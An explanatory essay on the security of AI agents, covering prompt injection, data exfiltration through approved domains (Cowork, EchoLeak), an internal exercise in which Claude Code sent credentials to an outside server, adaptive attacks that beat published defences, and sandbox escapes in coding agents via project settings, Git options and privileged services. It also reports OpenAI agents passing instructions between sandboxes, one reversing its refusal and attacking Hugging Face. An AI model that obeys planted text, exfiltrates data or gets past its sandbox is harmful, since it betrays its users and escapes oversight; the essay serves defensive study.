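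Isolating an agent on a personal computer blocks some tasks and interrupts the user, who can often switch the protection off. Anthropic sets its defaults partly by how well it expects users to judge what the agent is doing. Claude Code still prompts developers about some actions because they can usually read a shell command. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic gave them a virtual machine that is always on. This spares office workers the prompts, but their employer's security team can no longer see what the agent is doing in real time.

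## How does a manipulated agent do harm without escaping?

Anthropic describes the virtual machine around Cowork as dependable, but someone outside the company found a way for an attacker to get a user's files out of it without exploiting any flaw in the virtual machine or its kernel. Claude itself moved the files out, using permissions Cowork had given it for good reasons.

### Three ordinary permissions

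In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker controls, and a way to communicate with the outside. A mail assistant has all three once its user connects a mailbox, because the mailbox contains private mail, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can reply. Removing any one capability prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

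A single tool can combine all three abilities, though few people would combine them on purpose. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes. Users can also end up with the combination by adding tools from several makers, in which case no single maker can fix it.

By June 2025 Willison had seen such attacks on 14 products and features, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM, and on three more in the preceding few weeks. His list consists of attacks that researchers reported, so it doesn't show how often criminals succeeded. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left. After such a fix, the same text could still manipulate the model, but the model could no longer send out the data it had collected.

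Sabotage requires less access than theft, because an agent that can delete files, place orders or publish software can do damage without seeing anything private. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a case from January 2026 involving Cline, a coding assistant whose makers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. An attacker filed a report with an instruction in its title. The harm came mainly from what the attacker installed on thousands of computers, which was an unwanted agent with full access to the system.

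It is hard to keep an attacker's text away from an agent, even one that works only on local files. In October 2026 Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file of agent instructions that a website had planted on a customer's computer. The company sells protection against such attacks, but the route is plausible because coding agents routinely look for instruction files in the folders they open.

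### Files that leave through an approved domain

Cowork works on a folder that the user selects. All its outgoing traffic passes through an egress proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed addresses. The list included the address of Anthropic's service because Cowork can't run without it. In the attack reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

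| Barrier | What it checked | Why the upload passed |
|---|---|---|
| Folder limits | Whether the user had shared the files | The user had |
| Virtual machine | Whether code stayed inside | Nothing tried to break out |
| Egress proxy | Whether the destination was on the list | Cowork needs Anthropic's service |
| Anthropic's service | Whether the access key was valid | It belonged to a real account |

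None of them checked whose account would receive the files. Anthropic writes both that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and that its proxy was the part that failed. Both descriptions are defensible, because the proxy enforced its rule correctly and the rule was wrong. Testing the proxy against its specification would not have revealed the problem. An investigator would also find little evidence of such a theft in the logs because, as Anthropic notes about manipulated agents in general, the log just records a successful, authorised request.

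The repair ties each request to the session it comes from. Cowork gives every virtual machine a token, a credential with limited rights that belongs only to that session. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry this token, so it blocks uploads that use anyone else's key. Claude may still obey a planted instruction to upload files, but the files can no longer reach the attacker's account this way.

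Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. But code that took over the virtual machine's kernel could presumably tamper with the proxy, so the repair works best against an attacker who can only manipulate the agent with text and has no kernel flaw to exploit.

Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. When Anthropic approved its own service so that Cowork could consult the model, it also approved file uploads to any customer's account. Even a list with one entry can therefore be very permissive. Designers of system-call filters can choose among hundreds of separate functions. A list of domains is about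 as coarse as a system-call filter that could only allow or refuse the whole kernel, which would be of little use.

CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, draws a similar lesson from an agent that handled reservations. The agent's permissions limited which address it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

EchoLeak was an earlier leak of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's mail and company documents. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider only had to send the user an email containing instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. Its answer then referenced an image whose address contained the confidential data. The browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data out without a click.

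Microsoft had restricted where such images could come from, but the approved list included one of its own services, which would forward a request to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said no customers had been affected. The fix could not remove the underlying combination, because a mail assistant that ignored strangers' email would be of little use.

### Eleven attacks, sorted by principle

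Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and marked which security principles each one violated. A follow-up paper, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), uses the same cases. Most cases violated two principles and a couple violated three, so the counts add up to more than 11:

| Principle | Cases | One of the cases |
|---|---|---|
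| Secure information flow: data must not pass between places that the policy keeps apart | 11 | Claude Code could leak secrets through a network tool that needed no approval |
| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a coding agent, could open any port on its machine to the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without removing control codes |
| Tamper resistance: an attacker must not be able to alter the parts that enforce security | 2 | Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own security settings |
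| Human weak link: the design must allow for people's mistakes | 2 | ChatGPT's browsing agent copied a user's personal details from one site to another |

The 11 out of 11 for information flow is less striking than it looks because Christodorescu and colleagues apply the principle both to outgoing secrets and to incoming instructions from an unknown source. They cite it in the Devin case because the agent accepted such instructions. By that standard, almost any successful prompt injection would count, whatever the agent did next.

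We can learn more about the products from the six violations of least privilege, because a designer could have removed the unnecessary power beforehand. The count of six is probably too low. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also blames excessive privilege for an attack on ChatGPT's memory, since the app could contact arbitrary servers at any time, but the paper's table does not mark that case. Unnecessary power can also be hard to identify in advance. Devin's developers could restrict it to a safe range of ports, but which ports are safe may depend on the task the user has just set.

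Complete mediation, the principle most like an ordinary sandbox requirement, covers only three cases. In most of the other eight cases, as in the Cowork leak, the problem was more what the checks allowed than a request that evaded them. Tamper resistance also has a fairly conventional remedy. Amp's settings controlled which commands could run without approval, and Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from changing them.

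These proportions can't be generalized to all attacks, because the researchers chose the cases as representative examples, and co-author Johann Rehberger had found many of them. The 11 cases also aren't all pure examples of harm inside a boundary. The attack on Amp let the attacker run arbitrary commands on the developer's machine, and an attack on DeepSeek's chat service combined planted text with a conventional flaw in a web page. The list also includes a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak that, unlike EchoLeak, required the user to click a link.

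### When the user passes on the attacker's text

In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The request looked routine, and the colleague gave the prompt to Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

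The 96% success rate is for one prompt and doesn't mean that 96% of such prompts would work. Anthropic reports far lower rates on a prompt injection benchmark, and the gap is probably due to where the instruction came from. When a web page tells an agent to send out a password, the action doesn't match what the user asked for, and a model or a classifier can learn to notice the mismatch. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so defences that check actions against the user's intent had no mismatch to detect.

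An indirect injection, as Siu and colleagues define it, requires an instruction from an unauthorised source, so this attack would not count as one. The attacker deceived the employee, who was authorised to instruct Claude, and Claude then followed the employee's instructions.

Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. But a careful contractor might have checked first, because sending credentials to an unfamiliar server is suspicious no matter who asks. A model could learn to object too. However, developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to move credentials between systems, such as when setting up a new service, and a model that objected every time would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic was trying to reduce.

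Anthropic concludes that only the environment can reliably stop this attack. If the sandbox keeps the credentials out of reach or blocks the outgoing request, the attack fails however convincing the prompt is. Several newer sandboxes never give the agent the secret. In one that Willison describes, the agent gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key only in requests to an approved service. The agent can then use the key but can't leak it. This would have protected the credentials in the exercise, but not the files in the Cowork leak, because an agent has to be able to read the documents it works on.

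### Separate sandboxes, shared text

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in their internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string of characters to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked it up.

The cryptographer Green (2026) bases an argument on this kind of channel in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*. If two agents run in separate sandboxes but can both use the same mailbox, document or cache, one can leave text there that changes what the other does, without either having to escape. Green worries about a worm, a piece of text that persuades an agent to carry out some task and pass the text on to other agents.

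The main evidence comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. According to Green, agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. One agent had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but reversed its decision after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents".

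In Lampson's terms, the package store was a storage channel. Lampson worried about secrets flowing out through such channels, whereas Green worries about instructions flowing in. A sandbox built only to stop leaks might not restrict incoming instructions.

A rough calculation shows why a low success rate may not be enough to stop a worm. Suppose that each manipulated agent leaves text where $n$ other agents will read it, and each of them obeys and passes it on with probability $p$. On average it manipulates

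$$R = n \times p$$

further agents, and the text spreads for as long as $R$ stays above one. With an invented success rate of 1%, a message to 20 agents gives $R = 0.2$ and soon dies out. The same text in a document that 500 agents read gives $R = 5$. Limiting who can write to widely read stores could therefore help as much as making each agent harder to persuade.

The calculation treats the agents as independent, but they may not be. Many run the same model, and in Anthropic's exercise one prompt worked nearly every time. A 1% average could mean that one text in 100 almost always works and the rest almost always fail, in which case an attacker who found that text would succeed nearly every time.

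Green's evidence has weaknesses too. OpenAI's agents were in internal training and evaluation, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that they had reduced model-level safeguards. They had also exploited zero-days in the package store, so their case doesn't show how agents do harm while staying in their sandboxes. The narrower finding that text from one agent was enough to change another's decision does carry over to other settings. Green extends it to personal agents such as Meta's Muse, and expects a worm to hit Muse eventually, despite praising its container, isolated credentials and separate safety checks.

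An AI agent worm is still a forecast. In March 2026, Lemmer-Webber predicted one very soon in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*. Almost seven months later, Green wrote that OpenAI's researchers had shown models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but that nobody had seen this happen in the wild.

An agent can also pass text to its later sessions. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's store of facts about the user. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, even after the user had moved on from the document. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions. It also warns about agents that delegate work to other agents. If the main agent trusts a helper's report more than a raw web page because the helper is part of the same system, an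 attacker who manipulates the helper gains that extra trust.

### How far does the confused deputy explain these cases?

EchoLeak fits Hardy's account well. Copilot had authority from the user to read company documents, and when a stranger supplied the request, Copilot used that authority for the stranger's purpose.

The Cowork leak fits Hardy's confused deputy less neatly, because the attacker supplied some of the authority. Claude read the files with the user's permission and uploaded them with the attacker's key, which was valid for the attacker's account. Hardy's remedy, a separate token from each party, would have allowed the upload. Claude should not have combined the two permissions, and preventing that requires a rule about where the user's data may go. This is closer to Lampson's confinement problem than to Hardy's. Requiring the session token enforces such a rule by blocking every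 other credential.

In the February exercise, the confused deputy was arguably the employee. Claude took instructions only from the employee, who had the authority to give the order, so even perfectly separating the user's instructions from everyone else's would not have helped.

Some attacks involve no false orders. In August 2026 Rehberger got Claude Code to run harmful code by arranging the files it would download, and claimed that this worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out to Willison that Claude had never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". Claude was pursuing its user's task throughout but was wrong about what one of its steps would do.

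The largest difference from Hardy's compiler is that an agent exercises judgement. The compiler would have overwritten the billing file for anyone who named it. An agent can refuse, as the OpenAI agent at first did, which is a defence no compiler had. But a bad reason can also change an agent's mind, and the deadline apparently changed the OpenAI agent's. Because agents can be persuaded, attackers have started to borrow from fraud against people. One of the 11 cases adapts a trick that scammers use to get people to run harmful commands on their own computers.

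The agent's judgement also saves the attacker work. Hardy's user had to know the name of the billing file, but someone who manipulates an agent can describe a goal and let the agent find the relevant files and choose among its tools. A more capable agent will usually be better at this, so after a model upgrade, an agent can do more harm with the same permissions in the same sandbox.

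## Can manipulation be fixed the way memory bugs are fixed?

Manipulation probably can't be fixed this way in current language models. Developers have made models much harder to manipulate, but they have no fix that eliminates the problem the way a memory-safe language eliminates memory corruption. A low attack success rate still protects users, but how much depends on how many times an attacker can try.

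### Repairing a memory flaw

A typical memory flaw is in a specific part of the program, such as a function that copies data into a space without checking that it fits. A programmer adds the check, then confirms that the input that used to crash the program no longer does. Similar flaws may exist elsewhere, but this one is gone for everyone who installs the fix. A memory-safe language makes such checks automatic, which prevents nearly all flaws of this kind in code written in it.

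SQL injection is a closer comparison, because it also involves text that a program wrongly treats as instructions. Websites use the language SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a site looks up whatever name a visitor types. If the site pastes the name into the middle of a command, a visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command, and may be able to copy or change everything in the database. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and supplying the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command.

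David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it suggests to experienced web developers that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way.

### One stream of text

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter's software can label the CV as data, but the label is another part of the same sequence. A model can learn to treat labelled text as data, and usually will, but nothing in its design guarantees this.

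Developers try to make up for this by scanning text for injections, training models to put the user's instructions first, and marking which text is data. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture rests mainly on the poor record of such defences so far.

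Developers also have much less to work with after a successful manipulation than after a crash, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. They can train the model on the text that fooled it and then retest it on that text, but a pass is weak evidence that the model will resist a different wording. This is presumably why vendors' fixes for attacks like EchoLeak mostly changed the software around the model.

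### Instructions that an agent should follow

Even if a system could reliably separate every instruction in a document from the data around it, it would still need a rule for deciding which instructions are safe to follow. A customer's name in a database is never supposed to be a command, but an agent often has to follow instructions it finds while doing a task.

Christodorescu and colleagues call this ability dynamic instruction following, and compare it to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and runs new code, such as a plug-in. Dynamic code loading has long been a hard problem in security, and Android discourages it, but browsers do it on almost every page. A browser can identify the address each script came from, check that nobody has altered the script since the site's developer approved it, and limit what the script can access.

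Agents have no reliable version of these protections. It is hard to tell which piece of text led an agent to change its plan, and training a model to rank its sources of instructions makes it likely to obey the right one but doesn't guarantee it. Agents also have no equivalent of the site's developer, who decides in advance which scripts a page may load. People often give an agent a vague task so that it will find out the details, and they can't approve those details beforehand without doing the research themselves.

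### A trusted part that works most of the time

The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. Engineers try to keep it small and predictable. One predictable part is the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. If an agent's security depends on its model ignoring strangers' instructions, the model is also part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building a defence on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability.

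They point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Engineers can prove that some conventional software will always enforce a rule, but nobody can prove this for a model. Attackers can also use optimisation to search for inputs that look harmless but have the effect they want. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences built on such a model are "perhaps impossible", and recommend checking its decisions against reliable information from outside it. For example, a system called SkillFence used the owner's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings.

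A defence isn't weak just because it depends on chance. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which David C cites as a fix for the root cause of memory flaws, also works only most of the time. It gives each piece of memory one of 16 tags and can stop the program when it tries to use that memory through an address with a different tag. A stray address has roughly a one in 16 chance of carrying the right tag. The defence is still useful because the attacker usually can't predict the tags and a wrong guess can crash the program. But an attacker who wants to manipulate an agent can often buy access to the same model, search in private for a text that works nearly every time, and only then send it to a victim.

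### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against this kind of search. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but their tests had generally used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power.

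Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are fitted to each defence, and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the scores to propose better texts. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand.

| Approach | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
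|---|---|---|
| Add wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Run a hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

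RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the other ten were tested against prompt injection. MetaSecAlign shows how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be. Attacks on it had a reported success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, but an adaptive attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded on every test.

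The attackers could keep trying, and against the detectors, the search program received the detector's confidence after each attempt. The percentages therefore don't show that an ordinary attacker would beat the defences nine times in ten. The benchmarks also varied between defences, so the table is not a ranking. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a lightweight way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

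Image classifiers have gained some real robustness from a method in which developers generate strong new attacks against the model throughout its training, rather than training it on a list of old ones. This protects the model only against the kinds of attack the developers generate, which is a serious limitation for language, where an attacker can write almost anything.

### Success rates in 2026

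Commercial models in 2026 do much better than those results might suggest. In May, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The test came from Gray Swan, which runs contests in attacking AI models.

Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios. Gray Swan built it from 1,804 contest attacks that had worked well across several models.

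| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A gap this large shows that developers' choices matter. But this benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues warned about. Anthropic cites their paper in explaining why it also runs adaptive tests.

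In the adaptive coding tests, a Gray Swan program called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the tests with and without "probes", detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade, with longer training and more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
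|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Earlier Shade | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), a fair description of the evidence at the time. By September, a better attacker was succeeding in 91% of its attempts against the same model with the probes off. By contrast, a correct patch for a memory flaw still works when attackers improve, although they may find a different flaw.

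Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and a real attacker would rarely know a victim's task and tools so precisely. So the 91% is better read as evidence that successful texts exist for nearly every scenario than as an estimate of what criminals could achieve.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Every successful attack in the stronger test of Fable 5.1 came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, since the classifier could have been diverting the most dangerous texts. Still, the results suggest that a safeguard against one problem can make another worse, and Anthropic says it is working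 on how its classifiers interact.

The best result comes from a test of browser use in Cowork. Fable 5.1 resisted all ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that can block the agent's actions. Without those safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. However, zero failures in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3% of scenarios. The attacks also came from earlier work against Opus 4.7, so they were not fitted to the new model or its safeguards.

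Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

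Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. When VentureBeat compared three developers in early 2026, only one published how success rates grew with repeated attempts. An independent test by Promptfoo, an AI testing company, suggests why such figures matter. The success rate of jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations with several turns. Jailbreaks are a different attack, but they too get much easier when the attacker can persist.

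### From one attempt to a million pages

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $k = 100$, this gives about 9.5%. Anthropic measured 5 to 6% for Opus 4.7. Rounding could explain the whole difference, because a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give 5.8%.

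Attempts are probably not independent either. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one tend to all fail. Suppose that 92% of scenarios were completely safe and that attempts on the other 8% succeeded 1.25% of the time (invented figures). The average would still be 0.1% per attempt, but 100 attempts would break only 5.7% of the scenarios. The coding tests show this clustering. At Opus 5's rate of 0.39% with probes, 200 independent attempts would break about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but the earlier Shade broke 11. Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

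Suppose an attacker plants text on a million web pages and a different agent reads each one. At a 0.1% success rate, the attacker would manipulate about 1,000 agents, without needing to know in advance which ones. Someone whose agent read ten such pages a year would have about a 1% chance of an incident, but a company with 10,000 such employees could expect around 100 incidents a year.

The 1,000 is only an average, because agents that run the same model may all resist a text or all fall for it, as with a worm. Anthropic warns that one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, "compromises every agent that summarizes it".

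### Do lower rates raise attackers' costs?

Browser hardening made escapes too expensive for most criminals, though it never made them impossible. Lower injection success rates could do the same for attacks on agents. Cutting an attacker's success rate from 18% to 0.1% raises the average number of attempts needed from five or six to about 1,000.

Needing extra attempts is a bigger obstacle for attackers if failures attract attention. If each attempt had a 1% chance of alerting somebody (an invented figure), an attacker would have about a 95% chance of making five attempts unnoticed and practically no chance of making 1,000. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their text before it works. Anthropic likewise argues that real attackers are at a disadvantage compared with those in its tests, because they don't know how the victim has set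 up the agent and they risk detection if they try repeatedly.

Layering defenses might make attacks even harder. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat auto mode's probes and its second classifier independently, and the browser test is encouraging. However, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still worked against several detectors combined. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut Opus 5's failures from 91% of attempts to 18% but did not keep any scenario from eventually breaking.

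The main reply to the optimists is that an attacker loses much less from a failed attempt on a model than from one on a browser. A failed browser exploit can reveal a flaw that took months to find, which the vendor may then fix for everyone, while a failed prompt injection wastes only a paragraph of text. The attacker can rehearse on a private account, and may not need the same model the victim uses, since Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and it worked on later ones. In a mass campaign, each victim might see only one failed attempt, so only a company that observes many agents at once, such as the model's provider, could notice the pattern.

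Falling success rates should therefore help most against an attacker who wants a particular victim and has to experiment where that victim can notice, and much less against one who sends the same text to everybody and will accept any victim.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults. Those developers already had a fix and needed to use it, but nobody has one for prompt injection. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

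## Where have the sandboxes around coding agents failed?

If a language model will sometimes obey an attacker, its sandbox has to limit the damage. Coding agents are hard to contain because they run commands on developers' own computers, where access keys and unreleased code are stored. In 2025 and 2026 researchers reported dozens of ways to bypass their protections. Often the agent only had to write a file in its own project folder, which a program outside the sandbox then acted on.

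### Inside and outside the project folder

Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the limits OpenAI places on its coding agent. Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but the commands it runs can write only in the current project's folder, and they have no internet access unless the user allows it. The operating system applies the same limits to every program those commands start, but not to programs the user starts, such as a code editor, even if they work in the same folder.

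OpenAI put the line there because Codex has to work on the developer's real files with their real tools. Windows already had stronger barriers, but Wiesen found none suitable. AppContainer suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may need any compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the user's project, and home editions of Windows don't include it. So OpenAI built its own sandbox, whose first version blocked the network mostly by giving programs false connection settings, which they could ignore. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses the firewall to block one account's network access, but setting it up requires an administrator's permission.

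Other products make different choices about what to deny from the start:

| Product | Sandbox on by default? | Network access by default | Reading by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Off | Almost the whole computer |
| Cursor, an AI code editor | Yes | Denied | The whole computer, with a few exceptions |
| Claude Code | No | Once the sandbox is on, a new site needs approval | The whole computer, with a few exceptions |
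| Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service | Yes | Unrestricted | Files in the virtual machine |

Some of the differences follow from where the code runs. Vercel runs it in a small virtual machine on its own servers, so an open connection exposes less of the customer's computer. Vercel says the open setting is for installing packages and fetching data, and suggests blocking the network when an agent works on private data. Codex and Cursor run on the developer's machine, alongside everything else, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* both list a closed network as the default.

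Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic documents two other gaps. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. And if the sandbox can't start, for example because software it needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

All three local products leave reading unrestricted. Developers' tools depend on files scattered across the disk, and Wiesen notes that even simple reads often failed when the new Windows accounts lacked the user's read access. But Anthropic warns that commands can then also read files containing credentials, so preventing theft depends heavily on blocking network access.

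### Seven findings in four products

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published seven ways past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex and two Google products: Gemini CLI, which runs in a terminal, and Antigravity, a code editor. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, sort the failures into four classes:

| Class of failure | Findings | Products |
|---|---|---|
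| Incomplete list of forbidden actions | 1 | Antigravity |
| Project settings that act as code | 4 | Cursor (three), Antigravity (one) |
| Command judged safe by its name | 1 | Codex |
| Privileged local service outside the boundary | 1 | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI |

The forbidden list was part of the policy Google wrote for Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox mechanism. A Seatbelt policy can deny everything by default and list what a program may do, much as Janus did in 1996, or allow everything by default and list what it may not do. Google chose the second approach. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, says developers like it because it is easy to maintain and rarely makes an app crash. But the list has to cover every dangerous operation macOS offers, and Google's didn't. Lisichkin escaped with a variant of a method that Apple had addressed in 2023. Apple's fix did not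 help because Antigravity's policy still permitted the operations the method needed.

The largest class of failures involves project settings. A project folder contains instructions for building, testing and launching the software, and a developer's tools run some of them automatically. The agent has permission to edit the folder, and if it changes one of these instructions, an editor or helper program outside the sandbox may later run the attacker's command with all the user's rights. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, 2026) describes a case in which Cursor accepted automation settings that the agent itself had written, in a format that comes from Claude Code. In another case, an extension outside Cursor's sandbox automatically ran a helper program that the agent could replace.

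The editor is a confused deputy in these cases, since it uses the user's authority to run what the agent wrote. Its designers could once assume that people had written and reviewed the settings. That assumption fails when an agent under an attacker's influence writes them, which its sandbox's rules allow.

The Codex finding involved Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Codex let some Git commands run without approval because they normally only display information. But some options make these commands write files or start other programs, and Codex checked the command's name without properly accounting for its options.

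The last class involves background services that have more access than the agent, such as the one Docker Desktop uses to manage containers. If an agent can send requests to this service, it can have the service do things the sandbox forbids. In Cursor's case, this gave the agent access to the user's whole home directory, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73218*. Restricting the agent's own file access doesn't prevent this as long as the service accepts its requests.

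### How the vendors responded

Cursor fixed three of its four flaws in version 3.0.0 and the fourth, the one with the replaceable helper, in 3.1.2, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73217*. OpenAI fixed the Git flaw and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Cohen and colleagues list the Docker flaw as fixed but don't give its status for each product.

Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. It also called the reports "of exceptional quality". According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw.

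Google has a reasonable case for its lower rating of the first finding. Lisichkin says the escape worked only with Antigravity's Secure Mode off, although it is on by default, and with the agent set to run commands without asking. An attacker would also have to get hidden instructions in front of the agent. Lisichkin replies that people let the agent run commands without asking once they tire of approving them, which is plausible given how quickly Claude Code's users developed approval fatigue. How serious the flaw was depends largely on how many people used those settings, and neither company gives a figure. The lower rating is harder to defend for the second finding, which got past Secure Mode. The victim had to open a stranger's project, but developers do that all the time, so this is not much of an obstacle.

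Pillar sells software that monitors developers' computers for this kind of handoff between an agent and other programs, so it has a reason to present the problem as large and its approach as the answer. But the vendors confirmed the flaws, so there is little doubt that they are real.

### Findings from other researchers

In *Bad Vibes*, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) of the security company Palo Alto Networks describe a larger set of flaws. They sent vendors more than 80 reports about coding agents before they stopped counting, and they class 13 as sandbox escapes: four in Claude Code, three in Codex, and two each in Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They add that most of their other bugs also got around a sandbox, because the sandbox covered only the tool that runs commands. Every type of flaw they found appeared in several products, so one careless company can't be the cause.

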